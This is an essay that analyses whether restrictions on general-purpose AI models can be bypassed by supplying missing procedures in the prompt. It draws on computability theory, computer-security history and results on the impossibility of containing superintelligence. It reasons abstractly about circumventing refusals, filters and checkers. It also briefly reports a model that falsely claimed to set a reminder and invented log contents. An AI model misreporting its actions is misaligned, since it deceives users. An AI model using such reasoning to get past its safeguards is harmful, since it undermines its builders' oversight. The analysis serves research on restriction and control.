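# Whether capability restrictions on general-purpose AI models can be bypassed by supplying the missing procedure as input

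## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

A general-purpose model is a trained artificial intelligence model, today usually a language model, that performs many different tasks depending on its input. Companies that build and deploy these models often want to prevent them from performing some functions, such as helping with dangerous chemistry or, in an airline's customer service model, answering questions unrelated to the airline. A capability restriction is any measure meant to stop a model from performing some function. In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing showed that a single fixed machine can do the work of every other computing machine if the other machine's procedure is written into its input. If a general-purpose model is such a machine, users can supply whatever procedure the builder left out, so it seems that no restriction can last.

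The claim has been part of public debate. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued against licensing the development of AI models on the grounds that they are general-purpose computing devices. He wrote that nobody can guarantee such a device will do no harm, just as no manufacturer can make a computer that can't email a blackmail threat. He was writing about people who have the full model, and he granted that a company can offer the public a narrow service instead.

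Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, also compared a misuse-proof model to a misuse-proof computer, but for a different reason. Their example is a phishing email, which is an ordinary email with a link in it. The malicious content is on the linked page, which isn't part of the model's input when it writes the email. Their argument is about missing context and doesn't depend on Turing's result, whereas Howard's does because it relies on computers being general-purpose. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepted several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but held that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

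### Turing's universal machine

To define what a person does when computing by rote with pencil and paper, Turing (1936) described an imaginary device in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A tape divided into squares, each blank or bearing one symbol, represents the paper. The device scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of conditions, which represent the person's states of mind. A table of rules determines everything the device does. For a given condition and scanned symbol, a rule specifies which symbol to print, whether to move one square left or right or stay put, and which condition to enter next.

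Turing's first example is a machine that prints 0 1 0 1 without end, using four rules. Under the first rule, a machine in condition 1 on a blank square prints 0, moves right and goes to condition 2. Turing coded each rule as a row of letters and then replaced each letter with a digit, so this rule becomes 313325311, with a 7 to mark its end. The complete machine becomes the number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. The rest of the argument depends on this coding, because it turns a machine into a string of symbols that a machine can have on its tape.

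The universal machine, U, is a fixed machine whose tape begins with a description of another machine, M. To the right of that description, U keeps a record of M's tape, the square M is scanning, and M's current state. U compares the state and scanned symbol in this record with M's rules, one by one, until it finds the rule that matches. It marks what that rule prescribes, writes a new record with those changes, and repeats the cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* works through the whole cycle and shows that it consists of finding, comparing, marking and copying symbols. U's own table of rules never changes, so U is made to do something else by replacing M's rules on the tape.

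Turing's machines began work on a blank tape. Modern accounts, among them *What It Means to Be Turing Complete (Part 2/3)*, let M have an input of its own, w, and put the result in one line:

U(M, w) = M(w)

U takes a description of M together with w and returns whatever M would return for w. On a laptop, the processor corresponds to U, a Python script to M, and the file that the script opens to w. A system is Turing-complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it can compute everything a Turing machine can. This requires only memory without a fixed limit, behaviour that depends on the data, and the freedom to repeat steps indefinitely. *On Turing machines* (2022) describes a universal machine that Ken Moody of Cambridge programmed decades ago with three kinds of instruction. The first adds 1 to a stored number. The second subtracts 1 from a stored number if it can, and jumps to one of two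 places in the program depending on whether it could. The third halts the machine.

The condition "unlimited time and memory" matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some functions that a Turing machine can compute may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide.

### The Church-Turing thesis and the halting problem

The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method. If it is true, a machine that can imitate every Turing machine can also carry out every such method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for a method to be effective: it has a finite number of exact instructions; it reaches its result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error; a person could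 in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil; and it requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

Nobody can prove the thesis, because it equates an informal idea with a formal one, and Turing conceded that the arguments for it were fundamentally appeals to intuition. The case for it is still very strong, because several definitions of computability with quite different starting points describe the same functions, and no one has found a counterexample. The fourth mark matters most for capability restrictions. "Find the weak clause in this contract" is an instruction but not an effective method, because whoever follows it has to supply the skill.

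Some questions cannot be answered by any effective method. One is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any machine and any input, whether the machine will ever stop. Suppose a procedure H always did this correctly. Then someone could build a machine D that takes a machine's description, uses H to determine whether that machine stops when given its own description, and then runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own description, it runs forever if H outputs that D stops, and it stops if H outputs that D runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such H exists.

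A yes-or-no question is undecidable when no single procedure answers it correctly for every case. Turing's 1936 proofs dealt with close relatives of the halting problem, such as whether a machine will ever print a 0. Even a universal machine cannot answer an undecidable question in every case, because a user cannot supply a procedure that does not exist. The builder is also limited, because trying to predict what supplied programs will do by inspecting them raises similar questions.

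### What a language model does with a prompt

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. It takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the row and repeats. Although the weights stay the same throughout, instructions or a few worked examples in the prompt can get the model to perform a task that is new to it. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Paradigms for computation*, an essay on changing ideas of what computation is, describes it as the most impressive ability of language models. The essay also notes that the universal machine had already broken down the distinction between program and data. A prompt similarly combines the instructions and the material to work on in one piece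 of text.

A model resembles U in that its weights correspond to U's fixed table, and its prompt to the tape with M and w on it. How far the resemblance goes depends a good deal on memory. A model's context window is the largest amount of text it can take into account at one time, and unlike Turing's tape, it is finite. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) reports on a model trained to execute programs in a small programming language. Its window held 4,096 tokens, and the tests did not cover programs that need to hold more than that at once.

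Chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and can use as working memory. A model that has to answer at once must do everything in the computation that produces the next few tokens, but if it writes out partial results first, they become part of its input for later steps. Turing made a similar point about people, who can avoid more complicated states of mind by writing more symbols on the tape. These notes take up room in the model's context window. Whether actual models are universal machines in the strict sense is a mathematical question, and researchers have been publishing proofs about it since 2019.

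### Where a restriction can act

Data filtering is the earliest restriction a builder can apply. It leaves chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Unlearning changes a trained model's parameters (its weights) so that the model no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between removing information from the parameters and suppressing it in the outputs, and warns that people who call for unlearning may want one and get the other. According to *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), many unlearning methods only mask the targeted knowledge.

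*UnUnlearning* (2024) lists three places where a model can find information: its parameters, the input, and outside sources from which it can retrieve. Data filtering and unlearning remove information only from the parameters, so even perfect removal would leave the input open. A supplied procedure is a set of step-by-step instructions, a program or a body of facts that a user puts into the input so that the model can do what it could not do unaided.

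Trained refusals leave the ability in place. The builder fine-tunes the model, training it on additional data until it declines certain requests. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a survey of techniques from a policy research centre, described this as the main way companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic reduced harmful outputs. The model then helps or declines depending on how legitimate a request appears, and *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* stresses that all the model's evidence of legitimacy comes from the user. Scoping trains or equips a model to answer only requests within a stated purpose, like the airline's. The missing-knowledge explanation does not really fit refusals or scoping, because the model may be able to do what it declines to do. The question for both is whether the model also declines when the request includes instructions for the task.

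A filter is a separate check that blocks some of the model's inputs or outputs. It does not depend on what the model has learned, so it can act on a supplied procedure just as well as on a plain request.

Finally, a capability can depend on tools. By itself a language model turns text into text, and it can send a message or open a file only if somebody has connected it to a program that does so. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes some harmless cases in which users asked for actions the model had no tools to perform. One user asked a model to copy code to the clipboard, and it replied that it could not. Another asked for a reminder in two days' time, and the model falsely said it had set one. A third repeatedly asked for the contents of a log file until the model made some up. More detailed instructions would not have helped any of them.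 The equation U(M, w) = M(w) covers only the input and output of symbols, and a reminder also has to go off at the right time. The third user could have pasted the log into the prompt, but that would have supplied the data without enabling the model to open files. Howard says more generally that models only calculate numbers and become useful when somebody connects them to a system that can act.

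### The five conditions

For a supplied procedure to defeat a restriction, five things must hold together:

1. Universality: the model can carry out any stated procedure.
2. Statability: the excluded function has a procedure that somebody can write down.
3. Possession: the user has that procedure or can get it.
4. Admission: the restriction lets the procedure in and lets the result out.
5. Execution: the procedure runs correctly within the available time and memory.

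Of the five conditions listed, Turing's theorem bears directly only on universality. In U(M, w) = M(w), the description of M is already on the tape. The equation doesn't cover where the description came from, who controlled access to the tape, or how long the run will take. Someone who concludes that a model cannot be restricted because it is universal has assumed the other four conditions without arguing for them.

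Statability fails outright for undecidable questions, and for functions that consist in an effect on the world when the model has no tool to produce it. It also fails in practice for skills that people have but cannot spell out, such as telling a funny joke from a flat one. If another model has such a skill, however, the procedure can in principle be written down, because a trained network is a finite list of arithmetic operations. For a large model, that list would run to billions of numbers, so the difficulty shifts from statability to possession and execution.

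*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) concludes that a prompt exists for any computable behaviour, so a failure to get the behaviour is, in principle, a failure to find the right prompt. This does not show that a user has that prompt, and the same paper describes using a language model as a computer as a search for prompts. People often ask a model for help because they do not know the procedure. Those who have it as a finished program can often run it on a laptop, in which case the restriction on the model was protecting very little. The difficult cases for a builder are in between, where the user has partial or loosely worded instructions and the model's general abilities can fill the gaps.

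Whether a user can supply the missing procedure as input depends heavily on where the restriction sits. A model whose only safeguard is filtered training data accepts anything a user types. A booking service that accepts only a flight number and a date leaves no room for a procedure, however universal the model behind it. Most products fall between the two, and Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example applies to them. If forbidden text looks the same as permitted text, a check can block the forbidden text only by blocking the permitted text too.

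A real model has a finite context window, can run only a limited number of steps, and makes mistakes, so it may fail to execute a procedure that a machine with an infinite tape could complete.

A single procedure must meet all five conditions. It doesn't help the user if one procedure is easy to find and a different one is short enough to run. Most functions can be computed in many ways, so a builder who has blocked one way has not necessarily blocked the others. A restriction is secure against supplied procedures only if every available procedure fails at least one condition.

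### Multiplication on a machine that only adds

Suppose a machine can add two numbers, store results, compare numbers and follow a written list of steps, but its maker has left out multiplication. A user who wants 17 × 23 supplies the doubling method: list 17 and its repeated doublings, pick the ones that together make 23 seventeens, and add them.

| Count | Multiple of 17 | Needed for 23? |
|---|---|---|
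| 1 | 17 | yes |
| 2 | 34 | yes |
| 4 | 68 | yes |
| 8 | 136 | no |
| 16 | 272 | yes |

Since 23 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 16, 17 × 23 is 17 + 34 + 68 + 272 = 391. Doubling a number means adding it to itself, so building the table takes four additions and the final sum takes three more, seven in all. The obvious alternative, adding 23 copies of 17 one at a time, takes 22 additions.

Both totals leave out some bookkeeping. In the doubling method, the machine must also build the left-hand column up to 32, the first entry above 23, which takes five additions. It must then find which entries to keep by trying them from the largest down, which takes four more. Repeated addition needs a running tally from 1 to 23, which takes another 22 additions. With these steps included, the doubling method takes 16 additions and repeated addition takes 44.

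The gap widens quickly as n grows. Multiplying by n takes n − 1 additions by the repeated method. The doubling method takes one addition for each doubling, plus one fewer than the number of multiples kept, for a total of at most twice the number of doublings. For n = 1,000,000, the repeated method takes 999,999 additions and the doubling method takes 25, not counting the bookkeeping.

So the missing function is fully restored, and all five conditions hold, partly because of what the example assumed. A bare adding device that returns one sum without storing it could not follow the list, and the user would have to store and compare the sums by hand. The method can be stated in one sentence and is easy to find. A check that rejects the multiplication sign would admit the list, because each line is a plain addition, which the machine is meant to perform.

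The two methods differ on the condition of execution. If the user did the bookkeeping, a machine limited to ten additions could finish the seven-addition method but not the 22-addition method. The longer method also leaves more room for error. If each addition independently had a 99% chance of being right, all seven would be right about 93% of the time, and all 22 about 80% of the time.

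## Restricting general-purpose computers, 1936 to 2015

For about ten years the universal machine existed only on paper. Operators reprogrammed ENIAC, the American electronic calculator completed in 1945, by setting switches and replugging cables by hand. The mathematician John von Neumann's 1945 design for its successor stored instructions and numbers in the same memory. In June 1948, a small experimental machine at the University of Manchester became the first electronic computer to run a program stored this way.

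In such a computer, an instruction is a number. For example, 1050 might mean "add the number in cell 50 to the total", with 10 standing for "add" and 50 for the cell. A program can add 1 to this instruction to get 1051, which refers to the next cell. Early programmers worked through lists of numbers this way. Nothing in memory marks 1050 as an instruction. The processor executes it when it reaches it as the next instruction, but treats it as an ordinary number when another instruction fetches it as data.

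A manufacturer can't deny a general-purpose computer a function by leaving it out at the factory, because anyone who can write to the computer's memory can add it. By the 1960s many people were sharing each large computer and running one another's programs on it, so the people in charge needed another way to set limits.

### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else owns. The program could do its job perfectly and also pass the data to the program's owner, and the customer would probably never find out. Lampson wanted a way to confine any program so that it couldn't leak data, even if confinement stopped the program from working.

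The service can leak the data to its owner in several ways. It can store the data until its owner next calls it, write to a file in the owner's directory, or send a message. It can encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to see. If the system stops anyone from opening a file that is already in use, the service can signal one bit at a time by opening and closing files. It can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program running at the same time can detect the slowdown. Lampson called this last kind of channel covert, because nobody intended it to carry information.

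A program can't leak its customer's data if it keeps nothing from one call to the next and calls no other program. Lampson thought such total isolation quite impractical, since even routine requests to the supervisor, the part of the operating system that runs other programs, could open a channel. His workable rule lets a confined program call another program if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it. The supervisor must be trustworthy and prevent leaks through every channel. The customer determines what goes into the bill and into covert channels, such as the program's load on the machine. The customer can calculate the bill from published prices, and the supervisor can slow the program down or add pointless disk accesses until its load matches the customer's specification. If this takes too many resources, the customer can settle for a cap on the rate of leakage.

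Lampson did not prove any of this. He assumed for the sake of argument that his examples were a complete list of channels, and conceded that there was probably no rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He was also concerned only with data getting out. A confined program can still compute anything, so of the five conditions, his rules affect only admission, and mostly its second half, letting the result out. But his observation that confinement is a constraint somebody imposes on a program when it runs, rather than a property of the program, applies to any restriction. Whoever imposes the constraint does not need to understand what the program does.

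### Permissions that turned out to compute

An operating system also has rules about who may read, change or run which files, and about who may give such rights to others. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether anyone could work out in advance where a right might end up under such rules. In their model, a table records who has which rights. Suppose Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and lets Joe run the first and read the second:

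| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

The table changes only through a fixed set of commands. Each command checks that certain cells contain certain rights, then performs a short list of operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a user or a file. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give another user the right to read it. A table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can enter that right in a cell that did not have it.

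Harrison and his co-authors proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every set of commands and every starting table. They did it by building a Turing machine out of permissions. Each square of the tape becomes a user, and each user owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order. The symbol on a square becomes a right that the user has over itself, and the user for the square being scanned has a further right over itself, named after the machine's current state. Each rule of the Turing machine becomes a command that checks for the old state and symbol, deletes them, and enters the new symbol on the same square and the new state on the neighbouring one. When the machine moves past the end of its tape, a command creates another user. The right named after the final state therefore appears in the table exactly when the Turing machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide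 whether an arbitrary machine will reach it. By using a universal machine in the proof, they also showed that for one fixed set of commands, no algorithm can decide safety for every starting table.

Oddly, the model is capable of general-purpose computation even though it was deliberately designed to exclude it. Its commands contain no loops or jumps. It is still universal because users can issue commands as often as they like, the outcome depends on what is in the table, and the table can grow without limit.

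The theorem does not cover every system. An algorithm can answer the safety question if each command performs only a single operation, but such a system can't create a file and record its owner in one command, and Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman called these systems "not terribly realistic". An algorithm also exists if nobody can create new users or files, but the problem is then among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for those. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the paper, neither of which overturns the main theorem. One was in a proof about single-operation systems, which they repaired, and the other was in a conversion between two versions of the safety question.

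Harrison and colleagues thought designers had to study restricted systems or individual cases rather than give up. A designer who sets a system's rules can choose ones that are easy to analyse. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, notes that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

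### Cohen's fixed functions

In November 1983, Fred Cohen, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, demonstrated a virus he had written for a security seminar. He used the term for a program that alters other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. He first published the work in 1984. The journal version, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), reports five trials on a Unix system. In each trial, the attacker gained every right on the system within an hour, and the fastest took less than five minutes. Cohen avoided exploiting any faults in the system because he wanted to show that normal use was enough.

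He traced the problem to three properties of ordinary computers: users share information, recipients can pass it on to others, and any recipient can interpret it in any way, including as a program. For example, an interpreter can run text that somebody typed in as data.

Stopping viruses by removing the third property would require what Cohen called "fixed first order functionality", in which nobody can alter a program and no incoming information can influence a decision. His example is a system that can only display files. A virus sent to it appears on the screen as text and does nothing else. Cohen thought this could work for some databases and for electronic mail.

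Cohen gave several reasons why restricting systems to fixed functions would not work more widely. Nearly any system useful for science or for writing software has to interpret information in general ways. A less strict limit might be enough, but he did not know whether any set of operations richer than fixed functions could rule out infection. Removing the ability to write would prevent infection, but a program that writes nothing is useless. Making the interpreter unalterable is not enough either. One BASIC program can infect another even if the computer's built-in BASIC interpreter cannot be changed, because the interpreter, like the universal machine, carries out whatever program it is given.

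Cohen also proved that nobody can write a perfect virus detector. As in the proof for the halting problem, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector doesn't flag it. The proof assumes that the detector must never miss a virus or flag a harmless program. Cohen pointed out that for any particular virus there is a detector that can catch it, and for any particular detector there is a virus that can get past it.

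A defender could give up precision and block anything suspicious. Cohen found that rules of this sort for tracking where information had come from gradually made systems less usable, because each cautious guess withheld something from a person entitled to it and brought the system closer to complete isolation. The industry moved in the opposite direction, adding programming languages to spreadsheets, databases and text editors. Most users never needed these languages, and by about 1990 people had written viruses in them.

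### Doctorow's car

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to a hackers' congress, the novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) turned this technical point into an argument about law. He began from what he believed was lawmakers' rule of thumb, that they can remove features from complex, specialised things but should leave simple, general ones alone. Bank robbers escape in cars, but no parliament would regulate wheels to stop them, because nobody can make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. A parliament could, wisely or not, ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car without one is still a car.

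They misjudge computers because a computer, like a car, is complicated. A spreadsheet is a program the computer runs, but it looks like a built-in feature, so asking for a computer that doesn't run spreadsheets sounds as reasonable as asking for a car without a phone. Doctorow claims that we don't know how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the ones that we dislike, that the law forbids, or that cost somebody money.

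Some computers are sold to do one thing, such as play games or stream music, and manufacturers call them appliances. Doctorow argued that even these are general-purpose computers, to which the manufacturer has added software that prevents the owner from installing programs, stopping them or seeing which ones are running. He called the result "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box". His examples included 6 million music CDs from Sony that secretly installed software to block copying, and a Nintendo games console that disabled itself if it detected changes to its built-in software.

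Doctorow expected demand for restricted computers to spread far beyond music. Radio regulators, for instance, had assumed that a radio's properties were fixed at the factory, but a software-controlled radio can act as a baby monitor or interfere with air traffic control, depending on the program it runs. He expected each worried industry to ask for a computer that runs every program except the ones it feared. He predicted that all these requests would lead to spyware, and that banning particular programs would be "wholly ineffective".

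Doctorow said that we don't know how to build a computer that runs every program except the forbidden ones. Williamson (2012), in *Cory Doctorow at 28c3*, a summary for an organisation of free-software lawyers, likewise says only that no such computer is known. A stronger claim is true: no such computer is possible if users can do anything further with its output. Suppose a computer could run every program except those that compute some forbidden number, f. A user could run a program that computes f + 1 and then subtract 1 from the result. To prevent this, the builder would also have to exclude every program whose output leads easily to f, and there are infinitely many of those.

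This does not rule out two other kinds of restriction. A builder can make a machine that does far less than a general-purpose computer, or can make a general-purpose computer and control it with something outside the program. Doctorow's appliance is of the second kind, and it does restrict people. The owner of a console that accepts only approved games cannot run a spreadsheet on it, even though its processor is universal. His argument shows that the restriction can't be a missing part of the computer. Like Lampson, he treats restriction as something imposed on a program from outside.

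Doctorow's claim that such restrictions fail depends on two other facts from his history of copy protection. The buyer had both the disk and the computer at home, and once one expert had worked out how to remove the check, everyone else could download the result without knowing how it worked. These facts are important for a game console at home or a model whose weights anybody can download, but they don't apply to a computer in a locked building that customers reach through a network, because those customers have no access to the monitor. Howard's concession that a company can offer the public a narrow service rests on the same difference. Doctorow's strongest objection to monitors was political and doesn't settle whether they work. He wanted people to be able to inspect and stop whatever runs on their own devices, including the hearing aid he expected to need one day.

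Checking for approved programs is also easier than checking for forbidden ones, because the monitor only has to compare each program with a list. But if an approved program is an interpreter, the user can give it an unapproved procedure as input, as with Cohen's BASIC. The restriction holds only if none of the approved programs can run arbitrary procedures supplied as input.

### Choosing a weaker language

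Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a research programme on how to arrange this. The LangSec paper *The Tower of Babel* attributes much of the internet's insecurity to programmers who write the code that reads input without first defining which inputs are valid. Under LangSec, a designer defines the valid inputs as a formal language, meaning an exact set of permitted strings. Before doing anything else, the program runs a recogniser, which is code that accepts strings in the language and rejects all others.

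Languages differ in how much computing it takes to recognise them. To check that a flight number is two letters followed by one to four digits, a program reads from left to right and needs to remember only how far it has got. Arithmetic with nested brackets takes more, because the program must keep track of how many brackets are open. Only a Turing machine can recognise the most complex languages, and for some of these no program can tell valid inputs from invalid ones in every case. LangSec advises using the least powerful language that will do the job. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack* adds a reason that applies when one program checks a message and another acts on it. Both programs must read the message the same way for this to be safe, and there is a general method for deciding whether two grammars define the same language only for the simpler classes of language.

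Bitcoin, the digital currency launched in 2009, uses a deliberately weak programming language. Each payment comes with a short script that states what the recipient must provide, usually a signature, to spend the money. Thousands of computers run the script to check a payment, so a script that never ended would be a serious problem. The language therefore has no loops and no way to jump backwards, so each instruction runs at most once and the length of a script limits how long it can run. Scripts of the older types can contain at most 201 operations, not counting those that only supply data.

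Bitcoin's scripting language isn't Turing-complete, but that alone doesn't prevent it from computing particular functions, such as multiplication. In 2010 Bitcoin's developers disabled several instructions as a precaution, including the one for multiplication. Scripts could still add, copy a number and choose between two branches, so they can multiply by the same doubling method used on the adding machine. Without loops, the programmer has to write out every doubling, but ten of these steps are enough for any multiplier up to 1,023. By giving up universality, the designers guaranteed that every script ends soon. To rule out multiplication as well, they would have had to check what the remaining instructions could do in combination.

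### Ethereum's gas

Ethereum, a network launched in 2015, faces the same danger as Bitcoin, because many computers repeat every computation that a user pays for. Its designers wanted users to be able to write any program, however, so they kept loops and charged for each step. The unit of charge is called gas. A transaction proceeds as follows:

1. The sender states the most gas that the transaction may use and the price offered per unit.
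2. The network charges 21,000 gas for the transaction itself.
3. Before each instruction, the machine subtracts that instruction's cost from what is left. An addition costs 3 gas and a multiplication 5, while storing a value in a new place on the network's permanent record costs more than 20,000.
4. If there is too little gas left for the next instruction, the program stops and the machine undoes everything it has changed. The sender still pays for the gas.
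5. If the program finishes, the sender gets the unused gas back.

The Fusaka upgrade of December 2025 limits a single transaction to 16,777,216 gas. The default limit for a block, the batch of transactions that the network processes together, was 60 million. The smallest endless loop, an instruction to jump back to the start, uses about 12 gas each time round, so with the largest permitted allowance it would run about 1.4 million times and then stop. Because the limit stops any program that runs too long, nobody has to solve the halting problem to determine whether the program would have ended on its own.

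Gas makes inefficient procedures expensive. Multiplying by a million through repeated addition would cost about 3 million gas for the additions alone, while the 25 additions of the doubling method cost 75. This kind of metering affects only the execution condition, as do AI companies' limits on how much a model may write. It applies equally to harmful and harmless programs of the same length. A user can also save partial results on the permanent record and continue in another transaction, paying each time. Gas therefore protects the network from overload very well, but it would be a poor way to prevent a particular function that takes few steps.

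### The eBPF verifier

Linux checks some programs before running them in its kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel has complete control of the machine, so a faulty program running inside it can crash the machine or expose everything on it. Since 2014, administrators have been able to use eBPF to load small programs into the kernel, for example to count or discard network traffic. A part of the kernel called the verifier accepts each program only after establishing that it will end and will not access memory it is not permitted to use.

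The verifier first maps the program's jumps and rejects any program that jumps outside its own code or contains instructions that can never run. Then it works through every possible path from the first instruction without running the program. As it goes, it records what each of the processor's registers could contain, either a number between some minimum and maximum or the address of a known area of memory. Suppose the program reads a one-byte number x from a network message and uses it to pick an entry from a table of 16. Because x could be anything from 0 to 255, the verifier rejects the program. If the programmer adds a check that x is less than 16 before the lookup, the verifier follows both outcomes separately. On the path where x is less than 16, it narrows the range of x to 0 to 15 and accepts the lookup.

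Until 2019 the verifier rejected nearly all loops. It now follows a loop until the loop ends or the verifier has examined one million instructions across all paths. A program has 512 bytes of working memory on its stack. Users without administrator rights are limited to programs of 4,096 instructions, and many versions of Linux do not let them load programs at all.

The verifier avoids the undecidability that made Cohen's perfect detector impossible because it is allowed to reject good programs. Rice's theorem, a generalisation of the halting problem, rules out a checker that judges every program's behaviour correctly, but permits one that rejects some good programs and never accepts a bad one. If x is always small but the verifier can't prove it, the programmer has to add an unnecessary test. Programmers find this annoying but put up with it, perhaps because the programs are short and the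 alternative is to change the kernel itself.

The verifier doesn't check a program's purpose. A program that discards every message from a hospital passes if it accesses memory safely and terminates. A separate rule limits a program's effects by letting it call only the kernel functions listed for its type, so a program for filtering traffic can't call some of the functions available to one for monitoring the system.

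All this depends on the verifier being correct. At a hacking contest in 2020, the researcher Manfred Paul showed that it calculated some ranges wrongly, so an ordinary user could take over the machine with a program the verifier had accepted. Lampson had identified this weakness in 1973, when he observed how hard it is to write a trustworthy supervisor.

### Universality by accident

A designer who relies on a weak language has to be sure that it is weak, and people have often been wrong about this. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* is a running catalogue of systems that turned out to be universal without anyone intending it. It describes how people build "weird machines" from a system's existing parts, even in systems that seem unrelated to computation, and warns that attackers can use such a machine against the rest of the system.

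Templates in the programming language C++ are a well-known case. They were meant to save programmers from writing the same code for different kinds of data. In 1994, Erwin Unruh used them to write a program that made the compiler, which only translates programs, print prime numbers in its error messages. In 2013, researchers at Dartmouth College showed that the memory-error handling of Intel processors could carry out computations without the processor completing a single ordinary instruction. The permission tables of Harrison and colleagues belong with these cases, since nobody designed them to compute anything.

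A format can easily become universal, because designers add storage, conditions and repetition to it for good reasons, often years apart. There is no routine test for universality, and people usually discover it by building a computer in the format. If nobody has managed to, that may only mean that nobody has tried hard enough. A proof that a language isn't universal, such as the argument that a Bitcoin script must end because it can't go backwards, has to cover the whole language and be checked again after every new feature.

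Such an accident matters more or less depending on what the format is connected to. In 2019 researchers proved that the card game Magic: The Gathering can simulate any Turing machine. This is harmless because the game's only output is an arrangement of cards on a table. A document format with the same property is more worrying if the program that opens it can also read the user's files.

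## Whether a checker can screen every supplied program, 2016 to 2025

A builder can't protect a general-purpose model by giving it a language as weak as Bitcoin's, because people use such a model so they can type whatever they like. To keep some procedures out, the builder needs a checker that decides whether to admit each one. Cohen's proof that nobody can write a perfect virus detector suggests this will be difficult, and since 2016 several groups of researchers have made similar arguments about AI. Most of their theorems concern a checker that must be right about every possible program, which is more than a builder usually needs.

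### The harming problem

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) asked whether one program could establish that another is safe before letting it act. A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person. Isolating it completely would also deny people its benefits, so they considered a control that blocks the machine only when it would do harm.

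In their account, the machine runs a program R, and its input D is the state of the world. A function called Harm(R, D) returns true if running R on D would harm people, and false if it wouldn't. Another, Control(R, D), blocks the run if Harm returns true and allows it otherwise. Harm must return an answer in finite time, and computing that answer must not itself harm anyone.

The proof that no such function exists starts from any Turing machine T and any input I. Someone writes a program, HaltHarm, with two steps:

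1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

The first step is harmless, because a Turing machine only rewrites symbols on its own tape. The program reaches the second step only if the first one ends, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I. Anyone who had Harm could apply it to HaltHarm to find out whether T halts on I. Since no procedure can do that for every T and I, no procedure can compute Harm for every program and input.

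The proof does not depend on what counts as harm, because the difficulty is working out whether the program ever reaches the second step. If that step printed a joke instead, the same argument would show that no checker can always predict whether a program will print a joke.

The theorem concerns a checker that must handle every possible program, but a company has one model, and a checker for one program might be possible. Alfonseca and colleagues close this gap by assuming that R can imitate a universal machine, that D can include anything a universal machine could run, and that R has at least one operation that harms people. R can then stay fixed while D varies. If D contains T, I and an instruction to do harm once T halts on I, predicting what R will do with D is as hard as predicting whether T halts. The universality that lets a user supply a missing procedure therefore also rules out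 a perfect check on what the user supplies.

A real model may not satisfy the last part of the assumption. A model without tools can do harm only through the text it produces, so its builder has to define which texts count as harmful.

The journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), claims only that "total containment" is impossible. It allows for approximate checkers, whose error rate could be arbitrarily small but never zero. It also observes that people run billions of programs without proof that any is safe, yet they are confident for all practical purposes that their phones won't start a nuclear war. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

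### Particular programs

An undecidable question can still be answerable in particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and writes as many symbols as any machine with the same number of states can write before halting. No single procedure can recognise busy beavers of every size, but a procedure exists for each size, and these procedures have to become more complex as the size grows.

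The record for five states was a machine that writes 4,098 symbols and halts after 47,176,870 steps. In 2021, researchers still could not prove that about 40 five-state machines would never halt, though they believed it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, resolved the remaining cases and proved that the record stands. Whether a machine halts is undecidable in general, but people have now answered the question for all of the nearly 17 trillion possible five-state machines.

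A long program that goes through its instructions once is easier to predict than a short one with an awkward loop, so size isn't what makes a program hard to check. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed otherwise when they reasoned that, because busy beavers are tiny yet hard to predict, a superintelligence with vastly more states must be harder. Even Yampolskiy (2020), who argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people cannot fully control advanced AI, accepts that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully verifiable from its source code.

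However, the designer of a tic-tac-toe program chooses what to write, while the user chooses which procedure to supply to a model. A hostile user can pick one that is hard to check. The builder can regain control only by refusing every program outside some class that the checker can handle.

### Rice's theorem

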